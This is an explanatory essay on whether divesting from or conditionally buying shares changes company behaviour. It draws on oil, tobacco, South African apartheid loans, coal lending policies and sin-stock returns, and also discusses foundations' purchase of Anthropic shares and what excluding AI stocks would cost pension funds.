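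If the fund excludes both companies, sealing its wells would cut Alder's value from $97 billion to $95 billion, so its managers don't seal them. Birch's managers don't seal theirs either. If the fund instead buys any company that has sealed its wells, sealing would raise Alder's value to $98 billion, so its managers do it. Birch would be worth $96 billion if it sealed its wells, so it keeps leaking and the fund keeps excluding it.

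This policy has a drawback, because a company with a higher share price can raise more money and drill more. Say Alder ends up with 110 wells instead of the 105 it would have had under exclusion, and each leaking well does one unit of harm. If sealing prevents 40% of the harm from each well, Alder's total is 66 units instead of 105. If sealing prevents only 3%, the total is 106.7, and the fund would have done better to exclude Alder. Edmans and colleagues therefore think that conditional buying may suit fossil fuels, where managers can do a lot to reduce the harm, and that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, where they can't. The fund in this example must also be big enough to move Alder's value by $3 billion, and Wexcombe is too small.

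The fund's promise also has to be believable. Once Alder has sealed its wells, a fund that cares only about harm would rather not buy the shares, because buying them helps Alder drill. Alder's managers can foresee this and may leave the wells unsealed. A fund that also wants profits has a reason to keep its promise. In a later revision, Edmans and colleagues find that reform happens only if the investor's social concern is moderate, so the most committed investors may achieve the least. A published rule for readmitting reformed companies, like Norway's, might make such promises easier to believe.

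Choosing between companies may also do more good than choosing between industries. The Evidence-Based Investor describes research by Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, who conclude that shifting money within industries is more likely to cut global emissions. Builders still need cement if investors move their money from cement to software, but they can buy from a cleaner cement maker if investors move their money there from a dirtier one.

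### When no company is good enough

Some products, such as cigarettes, do serious harm however well the company behaves. An investor that keeps shares in the best-behaved cigarette company rewards differences that hardly matter to smokers, and gives the company something to boast about. This also puts much less stigma on the industry than full divestment would, because the public more easily understands a university that owns no tobacco shares than one that excludes only the worst tobacco companies.

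Excluding the worst companies also requires a ranking, and companies can improve their scores without reducing the harm they do. Critics of the Sullivan Principles made this complaint about companies in South Africa. Modern raters also disagree with one another, so a company has a fair chance of finding a rating it can advertise. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of environmental and social ratings that attributed 38% of the disagreement to raters covering different subjects and 56% to their measuring the same subject differently.

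Inaccurate ratings weaken the case for conditional buying even if nobody cheats. If Alder might seal its wells and still get a low rating, the fund has to promise to buy more shares to make reform worth the risk, and those purchases pay for more drilling. The fund could inspect the wells itself, but Edmans and colleagues warn that people may accuse it of greenwashing if it then buys a reformed company whose rating is still low. They recommended more disclosure in the 2024 version of their paper, but found in a later revision that it can backfire, because share prices then reflect the cost of the reforms more fully.

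The fossil fuel campaign began with a short list of companies and moved towards the whole industry. Swarthmore students originally asked their college to sell its shares in the "sordid sixteen", which Kemp and colleagues describe as American coal, oil and gas companies with appalling records on human rights and the environment. Many later commitments covered the 200 companies with the largest reserves. A company could hope to get off the students' list by improving its record, but it could get off the longer list only by owning less fuel. The longer list fits McKibben's carbon arithmetic, since oil warms the planet just as much when the field is well run, but it gave oil companies no reason to clean up their fields.

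### The foundations that bought Anthropic

In 2024 three American foundations bought shares in Anthropic from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. They thought Anthropic was the responsible AI company to own. The Ford Foundation paid $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table*.

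The foundations liked how Anthropic was set up. It was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that writes a social purpose into a company's charter, and a separate trust would gain the power to appoint some of its directors. Anthropic had also written a set of principles for its chatbot, Claude. Roy Swan, who ran the Ford Foundation's mission investments, said Anthropic put safety ahead of getting to market quickly. Omidyar Network (2024) referred to "governance failures at OpenAI" and hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect it. Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, also wanted workers to have a say when their employers introduced AI.

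The foundations had little power to bring any of this about. They got no special rights, and their $7.5 million was less than 1% of an $884 million sale. DatacenterDynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* reports that the largest buyer, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, spent $500 million. Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that the foundations were "under no illusions" about their influence. Omidyar Network praised the trust for shielding the board from direct investor influence, presumably including its own.

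The foundations bought existing shares, so none of the money went to Anthropic, and the purchase can't have paid for safety research or more powerful models. Anthropic benefited instead from the foundations' good name. They saw the risk that it might use their reputation without living up to its stated values, and said they would sell if that happened. The threat would be stronger if they had also published a test for deciding when it had. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) reports that the shares have risen 50-fold, which would make them worth about $375 million.

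A critic can accept that Anthropic is careful and still object that a careful company speeds up a race. When it releases a better model, its rivals have a reason to release theirs sooner and test them less. Its reputation may also attract researchers and investors who would otherwise avoid the industry. In the oil example, the fund's purchase led only Alder to drill more, but in a race Birch would drill faster too.

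Suppose two reckless AI companies each create 10 units of risk. A careful company joins them and creates only 6, but the extra competition pushes each rival up to 12, so the total rises from 20 to 30. The careful company's defenders could reply that a third reckless company would otherwise have taken its place, and all three would have created 12 units, for a total of 36. Rivals may also copy the careful company's safety methods, and if that brought each of them down to 7, the total would return to 20. Whether the careful company raises the total risk therefore depends on who would have taken its place and on whether rivals adopt its safety methods or just move faster. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

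An investor who wants to exclude only the worst AI companies could use independent safety ratings to identify them. Raters can check whether a company publishes a safety policy, lets outsiders test its models and reports the results. These checks should separate companies that do all of this from companies that do none of it, but they are much less likely to separate two companies that both do it, because the important difference may be how a future model behaves, which neither company knows. Safety policies are also as easy to drop as the climate targets that the Church of England graded. A decision that a company makes against its commercial interest is better evidence. Ellmen reports that in 2026 Anthropic resisted a Pentagon request to remove guardrails that stop its models from selecting targets autonomously. However, this is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to refuse a powerful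 customer than that it can control its next model.

Ranking companies also doesn't address the objection about the race, because even the safest company may be too dangerous. To address it, a rater would need a fixed standard that every company could fail, as the oil companies failed the Church's standard.

Leaving the industry would avoid these judgements, but investors would have to decide which companies belong to it. Some have increased their holdings in it while trying to invest responsibly. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff note that the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, made up a third of one Fidelity sustainability fund. A rule against companies whose main business is AI, like the Church's rule for oil, would exclude Anthropic but allow Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. The foundations would then have to sell Anthropic, which they chose for its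 caution, but could buy Alphabet, one of its largest rivals.

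## Whether selling shares deprives companies of capital

If the Ford Foundation sold its Anthropic shares, Anthropic would lose no money. People who defend divestment as a way to pressure companies don't dispute this, but they expect such sales to lower a company's share price, making it harder for the company to raise money for new projects later.

### From a share sale to a cancelled factory

Wexcombe's cigarette company pays out $5 billion a year and its investors want a 5% return, so it is worth $100 billion. If a great many of them decide to sell, they must cut the price, because the investors still willing to own cigarette shares already have as many as they want. If the company's value falls to $95 billion, the same $5 billion gives the new owners a return of about 5.3%. Buyers of newly issued shares will want that return too, so the company's cost of capital rises.

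Now say the company is considering a factory that would cost $1 billion and earn $51 million a year, or 5.1%. The factory was worth building when investors wanted a 5% return, but it isn't now that they want 5.3%. This is true even if the company can pay for it out of profits, because its shareholders would do better if it spent the $1 billion buying back its own cheap shares. Managers who act in their shareholders' interests will cancel the factory, and a company that keeps cancelling projects grows more slowly.

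All of this depends on the share price falling. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* (2015) gives the hypothetical example of a university that sells ExxonMobil shares for $9 when the market price is $10. Someone with no objection to oil buys them and resells them for $10. This is slightly too simple, because investors who buy more oil shares also take on more of the risk that oil does badly, and the dispute is about how much compensation they will want for that risk.

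### Berk and van Binsbergen's formula

Two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out an answer. They compare a market where everyone is willing to own every company with a market where some investors refuse to own "dirty" ones. The refusal raises the return that dirty companies must offer, relative to clean ones, by approximately

MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

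- **MRP** is the market risk premium, the extra return per year that investors expect from shares over a safe investment. Its historical value is about 6%.
- **V** is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value. The more dirty shares there are, the more the remaining investors have to absorb.
- **γ** is the fraction of all invested wealth that belongs to people who refuse dirty shares. Dividing it by 1 − γ compares the sellers' wealth with the wealth of everyone left to buy.
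- **ρ** is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. If it equals 1, the two groups rise and fall together, so investors can swap one for the other without taking any extra risk. The last term is then zero, and so is the whole effect.

In a 2023 presentation, Berk and van Binsbergen counted American companies as clean if they belonged to FTSE4Good, a stock index that screens companies on social and environmental grounds. The rest made up 27% of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the clean companies. Funds with an ethical label held about 2% of the money in mutual funds. With these figures the formula gives

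6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

or 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. If the whole of that fell on the cigarette company, its investors would want 5.0044% instead of 5%. Its value would drop by about $88 million out of $100 billion, and it would still build the factory.

The 2% is the easiest of these numbers to dispute, because it leaves out church endowments, Norway's oil fund and everyone else who excludes companies without buying a labelled fund. Industry groups put the figure as high as 33%. That raises the effect to just under 11 basis points, enough to cancel a factory that earns 5.1% but not one that earns 5.2%. The effect grows quickly only when sellers hold far more money than buyers. It is about 22 basis points at 50% and about 88 at 80%, where each dollar from willing investors has to replace four from unwilling ones. Berk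 and van Binsbergen conclude that investors would need to control over 80% of the market to make a real difference.

The formula gives an even smaller effect for a campaign against a single industry. If cigarette makers are 1% of the market, a fifth of all investors refuse to own them, and their returns have a correlation of only 0.7 with everything else, the effect is still less than one basis point. This is because the other four fifths of investors can easily absorb so few shares.

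Berk and van Binsbergen also checked whether share prices moved when companies joined or left the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021. Prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is a fairly weak test, because the largest fund of this kind, run by Vanguard, had only $12 billion in 2021, in a market worth about $50 trillion. A boycott by every public pension fund in America would be a much bigger shock, but the formula implies that even this would do less than campaigners hope.

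### What share prices did during the South African campaign

The apartheid campaign came closer to a shock of that size. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested its effect with an event study, which looks for unusual share price movements when news comes out. If a company's shares normally move in step with the market, but rise only 0.2% on the day of an announcement while the market rises 1%, the announcement may have reduced the company's value by 0.8%. Other news that day, such as a lost lawsuit, could also explain the gap, so researchers average over many companies and announcements, which mostly cancels out unrelated news.

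Teoh and colleagues studied announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders, and of companies' voluntary decisions to leave South Africa. Such announcements were frequent in 1985 and 1986, when Reagan issued a limited sanctions order and Congress later overrode his veto of stronger sanctions. They found little discernible effect on the share prices of banks and other companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

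They also found weak evidence that institutions' shareholdings in a company rose when it left South Africa. If that is right, some institutions had been avoiding these companies and then came back, yet share prices hardly moved. They concluded that the boycott mainly shifted shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries".

Teoh and colleagues attribute the result to the companies doing very little business in South Africa, and this is also its most important limit. A carmaker that earned 1% of its profits there would lose about 1% of its value if it had to leave and got nothing for its factory. News that made this slightly more likely would lower its value by much less. The study therefore provides little evidence about campaigns against a company's main product, such as cigarettes or oil.

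An event study can also miss small effects. If 50 companies' shares each move by 1.5% on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, their average still moves by about 0.2%. An effect of 0.44 basis points, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate, would lower the cigarette company's price by less than 0.1%, too little to detect against that movement. And share prices react only to surprises. Investors who had expected the Senate to override Reagan's veto would have sold before the vote.

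So the study makes it very unlikely that divestment had a large effect on share prices, even in the campaign where one would most expect it, but it can't rule out a small effect.

### The loans that nobody would renew

South Africa ran short of foreign money in 1985 because banks stopped lending. Loans, unlike shares, have to be repaid by a set date, and Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, explains how the country came to depend on loans that fell due within months. In August 1984 its central bank, the Reserve Bank, raised the prime lending rate to 25% to fight inflation. South African banks could borrow far more cheaply in New York, so they took short-term loans there and lent the money for longer at home. Debt due within a year rose from 49% of the country's foreign debt in 1980 to 72% in 1985, and the Reserve Bank failed to keep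 track of it.

Borrowing abroad for short terms to lend at home for long ones worked as long as foreign banks kept renewing the loans. Suppose a Johannesburg bank borrowed $100 million in New York for three months and lent it to the electricity company for five years. If the New York bank won't renew, the Johannesburg bank must find $100 million at once, and it can't yet get the money back from the electricity company. It has to sell rand to buy dollars, which lowers the value of the rand and makes every other South African borrower's dollar debts harder to repay.

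On 31 July 1985, eleven days after the government declared a state of emergency, news broke that Chase Manhattan would stop renewing loans to private South African borrowers and make no new ones. The Press reported in *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985) that the rand fell 11.5% within a few hours. Other American banks followed Chase in August, British banks began to withhold new credit, and even German and Swiss banks declined to fill the gap. The rand lost another 20% the morning after Botha's defiant speech. The governor of the Reserve Bank flew to London, New York and Washington to ask for help but got none. In early September South Africa suspended repayment of $10 billion of its $14 billion in short-term debt.

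Chase's refusal spread because, when one bank calls in a loan, the others have to worry that the borrower will run out of dollars before repaying them, so they call in their loans too. Share sales don't spread this way because the lower price attracts buyers.

### Politics or credit risk

Hirsch thinks the banks' main motive was "no doubt" the fear of losing their money, and the evidence for this is strong. South Africa's finances would have worried even a banker who knew nothing about apartheid. Citibank had already reported in March 1985 that it was hard to see how the country could refinance its debts on the scale required. The price of gold, its main export, had fallen. Its foreign debt had grown from $16.9 billion in 1980 to $23.5 billion in 1985, but because the rand had collapsed, the debt in rand rose from 12.6 billion to 60.1 billion.

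However, much of the risk came from politics inside South Africa. In December 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *South Africa Again Freezes Debt Payment* attributed the banks' decision to worry about the stability of the white-dominated government. Two months later, *S. Africa, Banks Agree on Interim Plan to End Debt Payment Freeze*, in the same newspaper, attributed it to violence in South Africa and activism in the banks' home countries. The violence probably mattered more, since it threatened repayment as well as the banks' reputations.

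Hirsch makes a subtler case for the activists. American banks left South Africa first, and they could do so because 85% of their loans there were short-term, compared with 57% of British loans and 31% of German ones. They had switched to short-term loans earlier than the others, partly because Mexico's default in 1982 had frightened them and partly because the sanctions movement was growing at home. Banks did not have to disclose their loans to other banks, so this kind of lending let them stay in South Africa without attracting protests. If Hirsch is right, the campaign had its greatest effect by accident, because banks that wanted to hide their lending chose loans they could call in quickly, and did so in 1985. The campaigners can take little credit for this, since American lending to South Africa had grown almost fivefold in the meantime.

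The banks' next actions also suggest that they cared mostly about repayment. In December 1985 Desmond Tutu and two other churchmen asked them not to reschedule the debt without fundamental reforms. The banks said only that reforms had to be enough "to satisfy public opinion in the West". The government promised some in January and lifted its state of emergency in March, shortly before the first round of negotiations ended. Soon afterwards the government imposed a harsher emergency that covered more of the country. In March 1987 the banks apparently made no political demands at all, and agreed that South Africa had to repay only $1.5 billion of the frozen loans over the next three years.

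The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act made little difference to these old debts. It stopped American banks from renewing loans, but Multinational Monitor (1988) reported that leaving a frozen loan unpaid did not technically count as renewing it, and that the Act allowed banks to convert such loans into ten-year ones. South African History Online's *4 October 1989* records that campaigners tried and failed in 1989 to persuade American banks to refuse another rescheduling.

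Other lenders gradually appeared. Small private banks in Switzerland and Germany arranged discreet deals, and Toronto Dominion offered two South African banks up to $24 million at a premium of up to 1.25 percentage points, until a leak embarrassed it into cutting its ties. In early 1987 more money flowed into South Africa than out for the first time in ten quarters. But credit stayed scarce and expensive, and according to Hirsch, the government had to cut short each economic recovery because it needed the foreign currency for its debts. He thinks this weakness pushed the government towards serious reform more than growth would have.

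In November 1986 Barclays sold its 40% share of its South African bank to the mining group Anglo American and two associated companies for $265 million. The local managing director said that political factors had "precipitated this transaction", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Politics played a clearer part in this sale than in Chase's decision, but the South African bank lost none of its own capital, because the sale changed only who owned it.

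### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Chase's refusal coincided with an uprising and a currency crisis, so nobody can isolate its effect. Coal offers better evidence because banks adopted policies against it at different times. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, scored these policies by strength and examined what happened to coal mining companies and the owners of coal-fired power stations.

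A study of banks' coal policies has to separate banks that refused to lend from coal companies that no longer wanted to borrow. Green and Vallee compared banks that lent to the same company in the same year, and found that those with strong policies provided much less money than those with weak policies or none. They then measured how dependent each company had been on the banks that later left. Companies tend to stay with the same banks for years, and most of these relationships began before any bank had a coal policy, so whether a company depended on a bank that later left was partly a matter of luck.

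The more exposed companies borrowed much less. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between companies in the study, cut the debt a company issued each year by 20%. Small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal were affected most. Few seem to have found replacement money from other banks or from shareholders. The chief financial officer of the Australian company Whitehaven Coal said in 2020 that its banks supported it really well, but in 2023 that coal producers were finding it increasingly hard to attract outside funding.

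Green and Vallee also found that companies with more exposure closed more of their power stations after the Paris Agreement and ran the rest more cleanly. Their draft estimated that bank policies had prevented a gigatonne of emissions between 2015 and 2021. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* reduced this to 0.62 gigatonnes, about five days of the world's emissions at today's rate. That is small relative to the carbon budget but large for a private refusal to lend, and no study of share sales has found a comparable effect.

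### When dearer capital makes a company dirtier

Even if investors can raise a polluter's cost of capital, the company may respond by polluting more. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) use the term "impact elasticity" for the change in a company's environmental impact when its cost of capital changes. They found that high-emission companies became dirtier when their cost of capital rose and cleaner when it fell, while low-emission companies hardly changed either way.

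Clean equipment usually takes longer to pay off, so companies have less reason to choose it when investors demand higher returns. Suppose a cement maker has $100 million to spend. It can patch up an old kiln, which will bring in $112 million after a year, or build a cleaner one, which will bring in $180 million after ten years. If its investors want 5% a year, the clean kiln is worth $110.5 million today and the patched one $106.7 million, so the company builds the clean one. If they want 6%, the clean kiln is worth only $100.5 million and the patched one $105.7 million, so it patches the old one. Hartzmark and Shue cite research which found that oil and gas companies in financial trouble likewise drilled existing wells sooner, at the expense of long-run returns.

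Their real examples are Travelers, an American insurer, and Martin Marietta, which makes building materials. In 2021 Travelers emitted about 33,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases and Martin Marietta about 5.1 million. If Travelers could raise capital more cheaply, it could use the money to cut at most 33,000 tonnes. Martin Marietta had recently invested in cleaner production, and if it went back to its old methods, its emissions would rise by roughly a million tonnes.

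A company might do well because it had become cleaner, rather than become cleaner because it was doing well. So Hartzmark and Shue looked at how companies responded to good and bad years in the rest of their industry, which a single company's emissions could hardly cause. They also used changes in investors' demand for dividends, since stronger demand makes capital cheaper for companies that pay high dividends. The pattern held in both tests.

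But Hartzmark and Shue measured emissions relative to revenue, and a company can get dirtier by that measure while emitting less in total. If more expensive capital makes the cement maker cut production by 15% and emit 10% more per bag, its total emissions fall by 6.5%. If customers then buy the missing cement from a dirtier rival, the companies' combined emissions could still rise. Green and Vallee's coal companies mostly had no cleaner way to burn coal, so they closed power stations, which helped the climate. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that other effects may outweigh the one they found, and they take no position on whether ethical investors have changed companies' cost of capital, which other researchers still dispute. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, selling shares has too little effect to do this kind of harm either.

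### Whether anyone else will pay

Some refusals to lend have failed too. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain kinds of customer. Those customers borrowed elsewhere because few banks were involved. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) found that bank policies against mountaintop removal, a coal mining method that strips away the tops of mountains, led to no meaningful changes. According to Green and Vallee, the banks did not follow their own policies.

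The coal policies worked better because the banks that adopted them had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt financing, and because they followed through. Coal companies also need large sums for decades at a time, and a new bank can't quickly learn what the old one knew about a borrower. By contrast, buyers of well-known shares can look up the price and buy within seconds.

Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing to fund a profitable project will stop it, even in the primary market, because somebody else will usually step in. They expect investors to do more good by funding worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. South Africa in 1985 and the coal companies are exceptions to their rule, because in both cases the borrower had trouble finding other lenders. A popular new share issue has plenty of willing buyers, so another investor would have taken the place of any university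 that stayed away from Anthropic's.

Wexcombe would therefore have the best chance of having influence if it joined other lenders in refusing to lend to a small company that borrows heavily and has few other sources of funding. Its cigarette maker is nearly the opposite, because a company that pays out $5 billion a year can build a $1 billion factory without raising outside money.

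## What exclusion costs the investor

If divestment cuts the cigarette company's value by 5%, its cost of capital rises from 5% to about 5.3%. Anyone who buys its shares at the lower price also earns 5.3%, while Wexcombe, which has moved its money into other companies, earns 5%. The extra return that the company must offer investors is the same return that Wexcombe gives up by selling. Campaigners therefore can't promise trustees both that selling will make capital much more expensive for the company and that it will cost the endowment nothing.

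By Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, divestment raises a company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. At that rate, Wexcombe would give up $440 a year on its $10 million, and the effect on the company would be negligible. If a campaign raised the company's cost of capital by three percentage points, enough to stop many factories from being built, Wexcombe would give up $300,000 a year.

Investors who sell early can avoid most of this cost. If Wexcombe sells for $10 million before the price falls and reinvests at 5%, it earns $500,000 a year, the same as the cigarette shares paid. If it sells after the fall, it has $9.5 million to reinvest and earns $475,000. But even an early seller gives up some income on later donations, because it could have invested them in cigarette shares at the lower price.

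The link also fails to hold if the price falls because stigma has led to a law that cuts the company's profits, since new buyers then get no more than a normal return. Campaigners can consistently say that they will hurt the company at little cost to the endowment if they rely on stigma, but not if they rely on making capital expensive.

### The sin-stock premium

If any shares show this effect, sin stocks should, because many investors avoid them on moral grounds. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied 193 American companies, 36 in tobacco, 62 in alcohol and 95 in gambling. Institutions owned about 23% of a typical sin company, compared with 28% for similar companies. Mutual funds and hedge funds held no less than usual, so it is hard to argue that professionals avoided these shares because they were bad investments.

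They then compared returns from 1965 to 2006. Their portfolio put equal amounts into every sin company and bet against companies in food, soft drinks, entertainment, restaurants and hotels. They adjusted for market movements and for three things known to predict returns: a company's size, how cheap its shares are relative to its assets, and how well the shares have done recently. The portfolio still earned 26 basis points a month, or about 3% a year. A second method, which compared individual companies, gave 29 basis points a month, or 21 without tobacco. They also found 21 basis points a month for 112 companies in Canada and seven European countries.

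Sin stocks were also 15 to 20% cheaper than similar shares, relative to earnings or assets. A standard formula values a share at its next dividend divided by r − g, where r is the return investors want and g is the growth rate of dividends. If r is 12% and g is 4%, a dividend of $1 makes the share worth $12.50. If the share costs 17% less, r − g must be about 9.6%, so the buyer gets 13.6% a year, 1.6 points more, which Hong and Kacperczyk round to about 2.

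A premium of two or three percentage points is hundreds of times larger than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives for a campaign against one industry. Hong and Kacperczyk tried to show that 2 points was plausible, using a model in which 10 to 15% of investors shun 5% of companies. But they also assumed that sin companies' profits vary twice as much as other companies' profits, partly because of lawsuits. If 10% of investors shun sin stocks, their equations give those stocks an extra return of 1.9 points, of which 1.4 would remain if nobody shunned them. An investor who sells gives up those 1.4 points but also the risk they compensate for. Shunning therefore adds about half a point, and even that assumes the investors who stay away are more than three times as willing to bear risk as those who buy.

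### Sin or profitability

Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, argue that investors earn no premium for holding sin stocks as such. Companies that make high profits relative to their size and companies that expand slowly have tended to return more than others, and tobacco and alcohol companies often do both. In American data from 1963 to 2016, shares in alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies beat the market by 0.47% a month after an adjustment for market movements alone. Once Blitz and Fabozzi also adjusted for profitability and slow expansion, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in America and slightly negative in Europe.

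If they are right, excluding sin stocks still lowers an investor's expected return, because it removes some profitable, slow-growing companies from the portfolio. But the investor can make up the loss by buying more of similar companies. Wexcombe could replace its cigarette maker with a profitable, slow-growing soap maker and expect to do about as well. Wexcombe's exclusion would then do the cigarette maker little harm, since investors would demand no higher return from it than from the soap maker.

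Divestment campaigners hope to make companies expand more slowly, though. If shunning had this effect on cigarette companies, adjusting for slow expansion would hide part of the effect of shunning. The adjustment for profitability doesn't have this problem.

How companies are weighted also matters. Hong and Kacperczyk gave a small casino as much weight as Philip Morris, but most large investors hold companies roughly in proportion to their size. Alpha Architect (2016) describes a re-examination by Adamsson and Hoepner, who weighted companies by size and compared them more closely with others in the same sector. The premium disappeared. Weighting by size can't be the whole explanation, because Blitz and Fabozzi did this too and still found a premium before their other adjustments.

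### A premium for boycotts

Luo and Balvers (2017), in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, defend the view that shunning a stock raises its returns. In their model, investors willing to own sin stocks end up with too many of them. To balance their risks, they hold less of any other company whose shares move in similar ways, even if nobody objects to what it does. The boycott therefore raises the cost of capital for those companies too, and Luo and Balvers call it an effective but "somewhat blunt" instrument. Boycotting investors buy more of these unobjectionable companies, which earns them back part of the return they gave up. So Wexcombe's soap maker might be a good replacement on this theory too.

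Luo and Balvers estimate a premium of 1.33% a month from 1999 to 2012 for each unit of a share's exposure to their boycott factor. This exposure measures how closely the share moves with shunned shares after accounting for the wider market. In data going back to 1963, the premium was only about 40% as large. Luo and Balvers expected such a difference because funds that excluded at least one industry grew from $160 billion in 1995 to $3.3 trillion in 2012.

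The estimate for the later period is too large to be a lasting cost of capital. The tobacco industry's exposure was 1.20, which implies an extra return of 1.6% a month, or about 19% a year. If investors demanded 24% a year from Wexcombe's cigarette company instead of 5%, its $5 billion of annual payments would be worth only about $21 billion. It seems more likely that tobacco and coal companies did very well over those fourteen years for other reasons, such as the tobacco companies surviving their lawsuits.

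### The later evidence

*Shunned Stocks and Market States* (Han, Li and Onishchenko, 2021) extended Hong and Kacperczyk's study to 2018 and found that sin stocks still outperformed, even though investors often compete away a profitable pattern once academics publish it. After adjusting for seven factors, sin stocks earned an extra 43 basis points a month between 1963 and 2018, and they did even better in the last decade of that period. Han and colleagues think this is because ethical investing drove more investors away.

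The difficulty with that explanation is that share prices should fall while investors are leaving, so returns should be lower at first and higher only afterwards. Hong and Kacperczyk found signs of this in tobacco shares, which trailed the market by about 3% a year between 1947 and 1965, as Americans learned that smoking caused cancer. If exclusion grew quickly after 2009, sin stocks should have done badly for a while.

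Firstlinks reports that a portfolio of 50 sin stocks lost about 6% a year from 2017 to 2019. This could mean that sin stocks never earned a premium, or that a boycott had begun to push their prices down, but three years of returns can't show which. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, Sagbakken and Zhang found no obvious premium for either the traditional sin stocks or industries that investors began to shun more recently. They did find that institutions were slowly moving money from the newer group to similar companies.

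There is stronger evidence that sin stocks have done well than that they did well because investors shunned them. A trustee worried about returns cares mainly about how the stocks performed, but a campaigner who hopes to make capital more expensive for these companies needs it to be true that shunning raised the returns.

### How much a whole portfolio loses

Excluding an industry costs little if it is a small part of the portfolio, even if its return premium is large. If the industry makes up a fraction w of the portfolio and returns x percentage points a year more than the investments that replace it, excluding it costs w × x percentage points a year. Blitz and Fabozzi found that alcohol, tobacco, gambling and defence companies together averaged 2.2% of the world's developed stock markets. With Hong and Kacperczyk's cautious premium of 2.5% a year, excluding all of them would cost 0.022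 × 2.5, or 0.055 percentage points a year, which is $550,000 on Wexcombe's $1 billion. Excluding only its $10 million of cigarette shares would cost $250,000 a year.

MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, simulated its world index without tobacco stocks from the end of 1999 to July 2018. The version without tobacco trailed the full index by 11 basis points, which MSCI called a minor loss. If that is a yearly figure, it would have cost Wexcombe $1.1 million a year, enough to fund many scholarships.

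The campaign against apartheid asked investors to exclude far more companies. *Financial Implications of South Africa Divestment* (Kurtz and Ramaan, 2008) summarises a 1986 study by Blake Grossman and William Sharpe, which compared companies that operated in South Africa with similar companies that did not. The companies in South Africa returned 0.77% more overall. The difference was 2.05% from 1960 to 1975, the only period in which it was statistically significant, and slightly negative from 1975 to 1983. A trustee who judged the cost of divestment from the earlier returns would have greatly overestimated it.

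Grossman and Sharpe also estimated that a fund could switch a $1 billion portfolio to companies with no South African business for as little as $4.1 million in trading costs, or 0.41% of the portfolio's value. The fund would pay this only once, since the new portfolio should cost about as much to run as the old one.

### Excluding AI

Some investors already want to keep AI out of their portfolios (Aylward 2026, *Can investors with ethical considerations really avoid AI?*). They would have to exclude much more than tobacco campaigners did. The Equable Institute estimated that the 25 largest American public pension funds had between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies (Chief Investment Officer, *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*). At the end of June 2026, such companies made up 10.4% of the total assets of CalPERS, the California fund that excludes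 tobacco, and 18.7% of those of Colorado's public pension fund. Their share of these funds' stock portfolios must be higher, because the funds also own bonds and other assets.

The table shows how much excluding each group would change a fund's return in a single year if the fund spread the money across its other investments.

| What the fund excludes | Share of the fund | If the excluded shares beat the rest by 20 points | If they trail the rest by 30 points |
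|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe's cigarette shares | 1% | loses 0.2 points | gains 0.3 points |
| All four sin industries, at their world weight | 2.2% | loses 0.4 points | gains 0.7 points |
| AI-related shares, CalPERS | 10.4% | loses 2.1 points | gains 3.1 points |
| AI-related shares, Colorado | 18.7% | loses 3.7 points | gains 5.6 points |

CalPERS had $65.2 billion in these companies, so excluding them would have left it about $13 billion behind in the good year for AI and nearly $20 billion ahead in the bad year. Swings of 20 or 30 points are large but plausible for shares whose value depends so heavily on one new technology.

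The research on sin stocks gives little reason to expect AI shares to beat other shares on average. Investors haven't neglected AI shares, and index funds buy them automatically, so they shouldn't be cheap for lack of buyers. Many AI companies are also expanding very fast, which Blitz and Fabozzi found usually goes with lower returns, although some are highly profitable, which goes with higher ones. Anyone who is sure that excluding AI will be expensive, or that it will save the fund from a crash, is therefore making a forecast about AI, whether they are a trustee or a campaigner.

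Exclusion has a cost even if AI shares do no better than the rest, because the fund takes on risk that earns no extra return. Suppose a fund holds only shares, its return typically varies by 15 percentage points a year, and it expects to earn 6 points more than a safe investment in exchange for that risk. Excluding AI adds 3 points of unrelated variation, which raises the total to 15.3 points rather than 18 because unrelated swings often cancel out. At the same ratio of return to risk, 15.3 points of variation should earn 6.12 points, but the fund still expects only 6. The missing 0.12 points would be worth $1.2 million a year on $1 billion. A fund that drops a cigarette maker can reduce this risk by buying companies whose shares behave similarly, but a fund that excludes all of AI has also excluded the chipmakers and cloud companies it would use for this.

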